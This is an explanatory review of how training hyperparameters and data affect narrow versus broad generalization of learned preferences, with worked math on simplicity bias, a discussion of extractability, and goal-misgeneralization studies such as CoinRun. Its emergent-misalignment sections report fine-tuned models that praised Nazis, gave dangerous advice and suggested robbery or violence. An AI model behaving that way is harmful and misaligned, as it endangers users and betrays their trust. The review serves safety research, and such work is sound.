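# How training settings affect whether a network's learned preferences generalize narrowly or broadly

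## What it means for a learned preference to generalize narrowly or broadly

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples and rewards rather than hand-written rules. It can learn a preference, which is a stable tendency to choose one kind of outcome or answer over another. For example, a chatbot may prefer admitting ignorance to guessing, and a game-playing program may prefer to head for coins. Training covers only a small share of the situations a network later meets, so its makers rely on generalization, in which the preference carries over to cases that training never included. Researchers describe this generalization as narrow or broad. Anyone who wants to control the values a model ends up with has reason to care whether ordinary training choices, such as how fast or how long to train, make it narrower or broader.

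In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward) to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line sat at a random spot in each maze, so its position gave no clue. They then put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

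That was a mistake only if the trainers wanted the agent to find lines rather than yellow things. The rewards were consistent with both goals. The only object in training was both yellow and a line, so a rule that rewards reaching anything yellow gives the same reward for every possible path as a rule that rewards reaching anything line-shaped. Any strategy therefore earns the same average reward under either rule, and training on a million more mazes of the same kind would not change that. Something other than the reward led the agent to favour colour.

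If the trainers wanted the network to pursue lines, then shape is the intended concept, the feature they meant to reward. Colour is then an incidental feature, one that accompanied the reward but that they did not mean to reward. A disambiguating example is a training example that separates the two features and rewards only the intended one. A maze with a red line and a yellow gem, and a reward for reaching the line, would have been such an example.

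In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do about equally well on fresh data from the training domain. The team retrained systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details such as the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights. Scores on ordinary test data hardly changed, but scores on tests of behaviour outside that domain varied from one copy to the next. Training settings could therefore matter for preferences, because when the data fit several preferences equally well, a setting chosen for convenience can determine which one the network learns.

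Sometimes a network scores higher by using an incidental feature than by ignoring it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement, so a network that ignored it would score lower on that data. The maze agent, by contrast, could have learned "go to lines" without losing any reward.

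### Two questions inside the word "narrow"

People use "narrow" to describe two different things about a learned preference. One is whether the network learned an incidental feature instead of the intended concept. The other is how far a behaviour learned in one domain extends to domains absent from training.

The question of which feature a network has learned to respond to arises in commercial chatbots as well as in toy mazes. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?" and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model had the arithmetic right, but something about the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Their explanation is that developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that wording or formatting peculiar to a chunk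 becomes a cue for that behaviour. This remains an inference for the commercial models, because the researchers could not see their training data. For Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, they traced several failures to specific patterns in the examples.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a learned behaviour spreads beyond the training subject. They fine-tuned language models on bad answers about a single subject, such as medicine. (Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset.) They then used another language model to judge how often the answers were unsafe. For a model trained on medicine, the in-domain rate is the share of unsafe answers to medical questions. The out-of-domain rate is the share of unsafe answers to questions about cooking, home repair or computer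 security, none of which appeared in training. A behaviour has little spread if the in-domain rate is high but the out-of-domain rate stays low.

A model can learn the intended preference but apply it too narrowly, or learn an incidental feature of the rewarded answers and apply it broadly. For example, if trainers reward a model for admitting uncertainty about medical questions, it might learn to do that but still bluff about tax law. Or, if the rewarded answers happened to contain the phrase "please consult a professional", it might learn to add that phrase even to recipes and poems.

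Both questions arise because some feature never varied in training. If every rewarded example is about medicine, then "admit uncertainty" and "admit uncertainty about medicine" fit the rewards equally well, just as colour and shape did in the maze. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about chatbot training, where the data show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show where it should stop.

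### When broad spread is wanted

Trainers want honesty to generalize as broadly as possible. Nobody can write examples for every subject on which a model might give a false answer, so honesty training that worked only on the training topics would be nearly useless. There is some evidence that it carries over to other topics. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Joshi and colleagues, in which fine-tuning for truthfulness raised accuracy outside the training domain.

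Developers want harmful habits, unlike honesty, to generalize narrowly. Bad examples can slip into otherwise good data, and a developer would much rather have a model that gives poor advice about skateboarding than one that gives poor advice about everything. No single degree of generalization is therefore right for every preference. A training setting that made all preferences generalize more narrowly would contain the bad habit, but it would also keep honesty from spreading beyond situations like those in training.

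### Emergent misalignment

Much of the recent evidence on broad generalization comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain starts to behave harmfully in many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

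*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes the study's two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for vulnerable examples for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the second control contained the same insecure answers, the code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that a classroom request explains the insecure code without any malice by the assistant, whereas adding vulnerabilities that nobody requested would fit a malicious assistant fairly well.

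How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions. The headline rate was about 20%, on eight questions that the team picked after the fact because the answers were interesting. On 48 pre-registered questions, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, take the gap as a sign of selection effects, which seems fair. Most answers were normal on both sets of questions. "Broad" in this literature refers to the range of subjects on which the behaviour appears and implies little about how often it appears.

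The effect is real, though uneven across models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o listed robbing a bank first when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct answers in the same domains did not become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models on the insecure code, only two showed it consistently in both training runs.

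*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) has since tightened the definition of emergent misalignment. It counts a case only if fine-tuning increased the misaligned behaviour, both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the training domain, and the change is more than a loss of ability. A model trained on insecure code that later writes malware on request does not qualify, because it is still writing bad code. Twelve of the paper's 13 harmful datasets are paired with a benign dataset that has the same prompts but good answers, which gives a baseline for the effect of fine-tuning on those prompts without the harmful answers.

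The reported rate of unsafe answers depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Mukherjee and colleagues had about 547,000 answers scored under two sets of instructions. The judge marked 25.4% of the answers as unsafe under their own instructions and 4.3% under a version of the original study's rubric. Rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, though differences within a paper may be.

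A learned preference also spreads less to prompts that are farther from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's internal activations for each test prompt, before any harmful fine-tuning, were from the average for the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less malicious on more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Part of this may come from the kind of prompt, because in three of the four datasets the open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data. Still, it suggests that being "outside the training domain" is a matter of degree.

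Third, misalignment can appear on prompts that resemble the training data only in form. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom version of the insecure code and, like the original study, found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they put the same questions in a classroom framing, the average misalignment rate rose to 7.1%. GPT-4o showed no such clear effect. A low out-of-domain rate therefore applies only to the prompts tested, and other prompts could reveal more misalignment.

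### The training settings

Seven settings recur in experiments on how broadly learned preferences generalize. Five are hyperparameters in the strict sense, meaning numbers that the trainers set before a run and that training does not change.

Three of these appear in the basic update. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers θ. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, works out a direction u in which the loss (the measure of error) would rise, and moves the weights the other way:

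θ ← θ − η(u + λθ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each update. The number of steps is the number of updates, which trainers often express in epochs, or full passes through the data. Weight decay, with strength λ, pulls every trained weight towards zero at each step.

The fourth is the rank in LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices, adding the product of each pair to a large weight matrix. The rank is the shorter dimension of these thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. A lower rank lets the weights change in fewer independent directions.

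The fifth is the strength of a KL penalty, an added loss that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, write the total loss as

L = L_CE(θ) + λ_KL · D_KL(θ, θ₀)

where L_CE is the usual error on the training answers, θ₀ stands for the original model, D_KL measures the distance between the two models' outputs on the training data, and λ_KL sets how much that distance costs.

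The other two settings, model size and data diversity, are not hyperparameters in this sense. Model size is the number of weights in the network, which depends on the model chosen. Data diversity is a property of the dataset: how much the examples vary in subject, wording and combination of features. Someone with a fixed model and dataset can still easily change the five hyperparameters. This may affect which of several tied preferences the network learns, or how thoroughly it learns it, but removing the tie requires different data.

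### Why a fair comparison holds in-domain learning equal

Suppose a model trained at a high learning rate gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions and 40% of cooking questions, while a copy trained at a low rate gives unsafe answers to 30% and 8%. (The numbers are invented.) The copy is safer on both topics, but possibly only because it learned less of the behaviour. The first model presumably passed through a stage at which it was unsafe on 30% of medical questions, and it may well have been unsafe on 8% of cooking questions then too. In that case, the low rate did nothing to contain the behaviour. A learning rate of zero would also give no spread, because the model would learn nothing.

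Kaczér and colleagues found that a KL penalty was quite effective against broad misalignment, but it also kept models from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. It also did badly on a harmless arithmetic task that called for answers unlike the original model's. A study that reported only the rate of misalignment outside the training domain would have missed both problems and counted the penalty as a success.

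One way to make the comparison fair is to pair runs with similar in-domain rates. Mukherjee and colleagues, comparing updates to different parts of a network, matched runs whose in-domain rates differed by at most two percentage points and then looked at their out-of-domain rates. They also plotted one rate against the other on a probit scale for many runs and compared the slopes.

Another way to compare training settings fairly is to match runs on training loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment mostly rose as training loss fell. They then fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, and looked for any run that had both lower loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions than another run. The largest such advantage shrank steadily as they sampled more answers, as chance differences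 would. This is modest evidence because it comes from one model and one dataset, but it shows how an apparent benefit can disappear in a fair comparison.

Runs also have to be matched at a level where the model has learned something. In the paired runs of Mukherjee and colleagues, out-of-domain differences were often close to zero when in-domain rates were low, so a comparison made only at low rates could miss a setting that matters a good deal once the model has learned the behaviour.

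## Simplicity bias: which of several matching features a network learns

When several preferences fit the training data equally well, gradient training tends to produce one that is simple for the network to represent. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It often helps, because the simple rule that fits a set of examples is often the right one. It causes problems when an incidental feature is simpler than the intended concept.

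*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020) showing how strong the bias can be. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to sort the images perfectly. The trained networks relied on the digit alone, and replacing the photograph with another left their answers unchanged. Using larger networks, adding regularization, training on deliberately perturbed images, and pooling several networks did not help.

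The bias follows from how gradient training works. Training starts with small weights, so the network's first answers carry almost no information about the label. Each update moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so the feature that lowers the loss most for a given change in the weights grows first. Once that feature makes most answers right, the error is small and so are the updates. The slower feature then grows little, and may stay weak even though it would have worked just as well.

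### A model with two weights

A logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, is small enough to work out by hand. The label y is either +1 or −1. The intended feature is x₁ = y, with scale 1, and the incidental feature is x₂ = 3y, with scale 3. The model computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and gives the right label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−ys)). The loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)).

Because both features always agree with the label, ys equals w₁ + 3w₂ on every example. Let q be the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. A gradient step with learning rate η adds ηq to w₁ and 3ηq to w₂. Both weights start at zero, so w₂ is three times w₁ after every step. Changing the learning rate multiplies both updates by the same factor, and weight decay shrinks both weights by the same proportion, so neither changes the ratio.

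The features contribute w₁ × 1 and w₂ × 3 to the score, a ratio of 1 to 9. Scale affects the contribution twice, because a larger input produces a larger gradient and also multiplies the resulting weight. If the two features later point to different answers, the incidental feature outweighs the intended one and the model gives the wrong answer. Longer training on the same data only makes the model more confident in that answer.

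Most trainers of language models use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each gradient (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *The Rich and the Simple*), so both weights in the two-weight model move by the same amount. Their later steps are also about equal, because the second gradient is always three times the first and the division cancels that factor (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The weights therefore stay about equal and the contributions are about 1 to 3, so the incidental feature still contributes more, but by a smaller margin.

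Now suppose that 5% of the examples are disambiguating ones, in which x₂ = −3y. The average loss becomes

L = 0.95 log(1 + e^(−(w₁ + 3w₂))) + 0.05 log(1 + e^(−(w₁ − 3w₂)))

At the start, the model gives every label a probability of one half. The push on w₁ is ½ × (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.5, and the push on w₂ is ½ × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35. Multiplying each push by its feature's scale again gives contributions of 0.5 and 4.05, a ratio of 1 to 8.1, so one conflicting example in twenty hardly changes the early result.

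Strong weight decay holds the model near this early state. The weights stop moving when the decay terms, λw₁ and λw₂, equal the gradient's pushes on the two weights. If λ is large, the weights stay so small that the pushes are still close to 0.5 and 1.35, and the ratio of contributions is again about 1 to 8.1. Solving for the balance point at smaller values of λ shows that any λ above about 0.033 leaves the model wrong on the conflicting examples, however long it trains.

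Without weight decay, the model moves towards using the intended feature alone. Once the agreeing examples are mostly right, they produce small gradients, while the conflicting examples still produce large ones. These large gradients push w₂ down until the gradients from the two groups cancel. When all examples are right by a wide margin, that point satisfies 0.95e^(−3w₂) = 0.05e^(3w₂), which gives w₂ = ln(19)/6, or about 0.49. The incidental feature's contribution therefore levels off near 1.5, while the intended feature's contribution grows without limit because every example pushes w₁ up.

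General theory predicts the same limit. Vasudeva and colleagues review earlier results for cases where some linear rule gets every example right. According to these results, among the rules that do so by a margin of at least 1, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and Adam towards the one whose largest weight is smallest. Here, that margin requires w₁ to be at least 1 + 3|w₂|. Any use of the incidental feature therefore requires a larger w₁, so w₂/w₁ tends to 0 under both optimizers.

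Training approaches this limit slowly, though. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent needs about 230 steps to get the conflicting examples right. After that, w₁ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Making the intended contribution ten times the incidental one would take more than 50 million steps.

### Early training in real networks

The early part of this arithmetic also applies to networks with a hidden layer. Hu and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model in the first steps of training. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, used that result to calculate how much each feature adds to the output of a wide two-layer network. The contribution grows in proportion to the feature's squared magnitude times its correlation with the label.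 For features with scales of 1 and 3 and 5% conflicting examples, their formula again gives a ratio of 1 to 8.1.

Examples with a common incidental feature therefore become separable from the exceptions early in training. Suppose most waterbirds in a dataset appear over water. The background quickly pushes the network's output towards the right label for these birds, but pushes it the other way for waterbirds over land. After a few updates the two groups have visibly different outputs, even though nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

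The separation requires that the incidental feature be common and large in magnitude, and that there be few enough exceptions. A second theorem covers the effect of noise slightly later in training. The output on typical examples depends almost entirely on the incidental feature if that feature varies much less, relative to its size, than the intended one, even when the intended one predicts the label better.

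Yang and colleagues checked this on coloured handwritten digits. There were five classes, and 99.5% of the training images in each class had a colour distinct to that class. In the first two epochs, the output of a small convolutional network depended almost entirely on colour. After ordinary training, average test accuracy was 20.1%, about chance for five classes, and accuracy on the worst combination of class and colour was zero.

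They then used the early separation to design a remedy. Their method clusters the examples of each class by the network's output after an epoch or two, then samples the small clusters more often during training. Accuracy on the worst group rose from zero to 83.0% on the coloured digits and from 62.6% to 91.6% on the waterbird images. On a set of ordinary photographs, the method revealed that the network had labelled frogs as insects because it linked green leaves to the "insect" class. The remedy needs some examples in which the two features disagree, and data like the maze with its single yellow line has none.

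### What a linear model leaves out

The two-weight linear model can get the conflicting examples right only by using the intended feature, and it eventually does. A large network can memorize them instead, so longer training won't necessarily make it use the intended feature. Yang and colleagues describe a network that keeps using the incidental feature, which brings the loss on most examples close to zero, and later fits the few exceptions one by one with more complicated functions. It then has high training accuracy but still fails on new exceptions.

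Hidden layers can also bias a network towards features that are larger in the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data with two features and varied separately how well each predicted the label and how large it was in the input. They compared each network's reliance on the features with that of the best possible classifier, and linear models came close to matching it. A single hidden layer with a standard nonlinearity (ReLU or tanh) introduced a bias towards the larger feature, and adding depth increased it. When the difference in scale was large enough, networks relied on the larger feature even when it predicted the label less well.

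Linear models did so well here, even though scale decided everything in the two-weight model, because the data were different. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature sometimes pointed to the wrong label, so a single set of weights fitted best. A linear model that trains for long enough reaches those weights, giving a feature with three times the scale a weight one third as large. The data in the two-weight model had no such conflicts, so no single set of weights fitted best.

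Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for very wide two-layer networks with a ReLU layer, assuming little noise. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and separation, where separation is the distance between the two classes along that feature. Consistent with this rule, a standard vision network trained on pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours both indicated the label, relied more on the larger shape. This may help explain why image classifiers often respond to backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does.

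Finally, unlike a linear model, a deep network can learn a feature without using it in its answers. Vasudeva and colleagues trained image networks on a version of the digit-and-photograph task in which the photograph always matched the label and the digit matched it 95% of the time, the same proportions as in the worked example with conflicts. With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy on the worst group of test images was 0.8%. Refitting only the trained network's last layer on balanced data raised it to 71%, so the network had learned a good deal about cars and trucks that its original answers did not reflect. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* examines the strongest components of the trained weights and similarly finds that networks generally do learn the photograph feature.

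Adam did better in the same test, reaching 14% accuracy on the worst group before refitting and 85% after. Vasudeva and colleagues found the same advantage in several other datasets with incidental features. They also proved that, for one simple kind of data, gradient descent learns a straight boundary while a simplified Adam learns a bent one closer to the ideal. The choice of optimizer can therefore affect which feature a network uses. But even with Adam, the network gets most of the worst group's images wrong before refitting, as we would expect from the ratio of 1 to 3 in the two-weight model.

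### Extractability and evidence

In a language model, "scale" has no obvious meaning for a feature such as "the verb agrees with its subject". Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, instead used extractability, which is how easily a feature can be read out of a network's existing representations. They wanted to explain why a model would use a worse feature when a better one was available. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the language model BERT would accept that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the same words appear in both. Yet other researchers had recovered information about who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy.

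To measure extractability, they trained a classifier to detect the feature from a growing set of examples, and at each stage counted the bits needed to encode the next labels using its predictions:

MDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

MDL stands for minimum description length, and pᵢ is the classifier trained on the examples before example i. The MDL is small if the classifier quickly learns to detect the feature. Relative extractability is the MDL of the incidental feature divided by the MDL of the intended one, so a value above 1 means the intended feature is easier to detect.

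Lovering and colleagues' second quantity is evidence, the share of training examples that contain the incidental feature without the intended one. They predicted that a model needs more of these disambiguating examples the harder the intended feature is to extract relative to the incidental one.

They first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten symbols. The incidental feature was always the presence of the symbol 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the symbol 1, which is about equally easy to detect, the network made no errors even when only 0.1% of the training examples were disambiguating. When the intended feature was that the first and last symbols match, the intended feature's MDL was about a thousand times that of the incidental feature. In that case, the network failed to learn the right rule even when a large share of the examples showed that the symbol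 2 was irrelevant.

In the next test, pretrained language models had to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones in 20 datasets, each with a different pair of features. In one dataset, the intended feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the incidental feature was a singular noun just before the verb. For each pair, the team recorded the lowest rate of disambiguating examples at which the model performed almost perfectly. This rate fell as relative extractability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract, models often learned it with no disambiguating examples.

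These correlations are strong for experiments of this kind, but they cover only three grammatical phenomena. They also do not show that extractability causes a network to learn one feature over another. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing for causation by changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning.

Developers often shape preferences with rewards rather than labelled answers, so it matters whether the same pattern holds under reinforcement learning. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* by training GPT-2 with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model continued the openings of film reviews. It earned a reward for positive text if the prompt contained the intended feature and for negative text if it did not.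 A second language model scored the sentiment.

They used six pairs of features in the sentiment task. When training contained no disambiguating prompts, the reward on prompts where the features disagreed was higher for pairs with a more extractable intended feature. They describe the correlations as statistically significant but give no coefficients. The amount of evidence needed also followed the prediction:

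| Intended feature | Incidental feature | Relative extractability | Disambiguating prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |
| The word "film" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

The first and last rows contain the same two features with their roles exchanged, and the dash was easier to learn in both. GPT-2 learned to respond to the dash without help when the trainers intended it to, but learned the other feature only when half the prompts contradicted the dash.

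Similar trends appeared in a larger GPT-2, in a second task based on toxic language, and in a small transformer trained from scratch to write rising or falling sequences of digits. Reinforcement learning was less reliable than supervised training on prompts that contained only the intended feature. The model often failed on these prompts even when it had learned to disregard the incidental feature when that appeared alone. With the even-spaces rule and many disambiguating prompts, reward also fell sharply on prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had stopped using the hard feature and learned to write negative text every time. They also excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, and every task had only one incidental feature, so results in real training are likely to be less clear-cut.

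The trade-off between ease and evidence can be put in a single formula. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule has a fixed cost C, the bits needed to describe the rule, and a running cost D, the extra bits per example caused by its imperfect predictions. With N examples the total is C + N·D. The intended rule becomes cheaper than the incidental one when

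N > (C_intended − C_incidental) / (D_incidental − D_intended)

If the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the simpler rule, but encodes the training labels with 0.1 fewer bits per example, the learner switches to the intended rule at 10,000 examples. If both rules predict the training labels equally well, the learner never switches, because more examples do nothing to offset the intended rule's longer description.

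Marty and colleagues tested the formula on coloured digits, estimating C with the same kind of measurement as Lovering and colleagues. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data did not always make networks rely more on the intended feature. In one set-up, each image also carried a watermark that was harder to learn than the digit but predicted the label better. Networks relied most on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and shifted to the watermark with more data. Simplicity bias had favoured the digit over the watermark because the digit was simpler.

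### Simple for which network?

Researchers have no agreed definition of simplicity. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several: a boundary made of few straight pieces, a function that varies slowly, one that a small network can learn, one that a linear readout can detect before training, and one that a short computer program can describe. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases. Extractability has the advantage of being measurable for a particular network, but such measures may partly reflect the training data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label.

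Paren's experiments suggest that the type of network matters. He trained transformers and plain feed-forward networks to compute whether a hidden subset of input bits contained an odd number of ones, a task that gets harder as the input gets longer. The transformers did better with noisy features but did poorly on features with longer inputs, even when those features predicted the label very well. The feed-forward networks improved steadily on long inputs as data increased. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting and used a different learning rate and regularization, so architecture may not account for the whole difference.

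Pretraining also matters because it can make a feature easy to read out even when that feature is complex for a network trained from scratch. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, a network with simple pretrained word vectors could learn the intended feature in isolation in only 11 of the 20 datasets, while BERT and T5 learned it in all 20. A rule's length in English is therefore a poor guide to how simple it is for a pretrained model.

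### Why the broad rule can be the easier one

The same reasoning applies to how far a preference spreads. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on harmful medical advice. "Give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers only about medicine" fit every example equally well. The second rule also requires checking the topic, which never lowers the training loss because every question is about medicine.

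The two-weight model can represent this choice. Let one weight make answers more harmful on every topic and the other only on medical questions. Suppose pretraining has given the general weight a scale of 3 and the medical weight a scale of 1 (both numbers are invented). After gradient descent on medical examples, the general weight again contributes nine times as much to the change as the medical one. Only the general weight acts on a cooking question, so 90% of the change carries over. To confine the change to medicine, the medical weight would have to produce all of it, and would need to be three times as large as a general weight with the same effect.

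Soligo and colleagues (2026) make this kind of argument about real language models. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, a model becomes broadly misaligned more easily than narrowly misaligned because the broad solution is more stable and needs a smaller change in the weights, measured by its norm. Zhang and colleagues also say the work used measures of efficiency and stability to show that the general solution is much easier to reach. Kaczér and colleagues add that a KL penalty suppressed the broad behaviour in that work, but that misalignment spread after very little training without the penalty. This would be expected if the narrow solution were harder to stay in, and Zhang and colleagues' failure to find a narrower solution at equal loss is also consistent with that explanation.

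Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training, so behaviours from pretraining return without the model learning any broad harmful rule. In support of this, Kaczér and colleagues note that even benign fine-tuning data can cause some misalignment, though much less than harmful data. But this can explain only part of the misalignment, since the models that Wang and colleagues trained on correct advice stayed aligned. Zhang and colleagues also compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions, question by question. The harmlessness scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3, so some of the pattern seems to come from pretraining, but most of it does not.

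A second explanation involves personas, which are internal directions that correspond to a character such as a malicious assistant. Kaczér and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found a small number of internal features in GPT-4o that could produce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. This fits the simplicity argument, because if a model already has a direction for malicious behaviour, strengthening it is a simple way to fit the harmful examples, and that direction is not specific to medicine.

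The explanation that competes more directly with simplicity is that a behaviour spreads from medical questions to cooking questions because the model already represents them similarly, whether or not a general rule would be simpler. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed a model's activations in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The changes tended to be more similar for test prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, at least at the last token of the prompt.

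The two views differ most in what they predict for distant topics. A rule with no condition on topic should affect distant topics about as much as nearby ones, while an effect caused by overlap between prompts should fade with distance. Li and colleagues found that malice tended to fade with distance from the training data, which gives some support to the overlap explanation. Both explanations could be partly right, since an easily learned general direction could produce the behaviour while a prompt's similarity to the training prompts determines how strongly it appears.

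## Diverse training data and examples that tell features apart

When training rewards two preferences equally, trainers can favor one by adding examples that reward it and not the other. Much of the variety in a dataset doesn't separate the two. A collection of waterbird photographs could cover a hundred species in all weathers, but if every bird is over water, the background still predicts the label perfectly.

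### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained it on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward in every level.

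The trained agent reliably reached the end of such levels. When the team moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agent still played competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one rewarded in training. An agent that gets stuck or dies has a capability failure instead.

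Their formal definition compares how probable the agent's path τ is under two explanations. p_agt(τ) is the path's average probability among agents pursuing various goals, and p_dev(τ) is its average probability among fixed rules that turn observations into actions without any goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). The team could calculate these probabilities in a small grid, but they concede that this quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

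Training on the 100,000 layouts did not prevent goal misgeneralization, which requires some variety in layouts. Agents trained on too few levels tend to memorize sequences of moves that fail in other levels. The CoinRun agent trained on varied layouts, so it learned skills that worked in new levels, and it used them to run past the coin.

In a further test, the team let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The same training run had thus produced different incidental preferences in two parts of the system, one for moving right and one for touching the wall.

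The team then trained agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. The coins also do not have to appear in every position during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with a different training algorithm, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level.

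Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. The agent still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. They then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. Performance in fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

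### What the wrong preference costs in training

One way to make sense of these results is to ask how much reward an incidental preference loses during training. On average, this is

loss = α × C

where α is the share of training situations in which the two preferences lead to different behaviour, and C is the average reward lost in each. An agent that runs past the coin may earn nothing in that level, so C is large and even an α of 2% can matter. A mouse that heads for the corner when the cheese is two squares away is nearly there. It loses little, even if most of the mazes are disambiguating examples. This may be why the cheese had to move so far, though the team did not test that explanation.

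Shah and colleagues built a game, Monster Gridworld, in which α depends on how long each episode lasts. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Each apple is worth one point. If a monster catches the agent without a shield, the agent loses a point. If the agent has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

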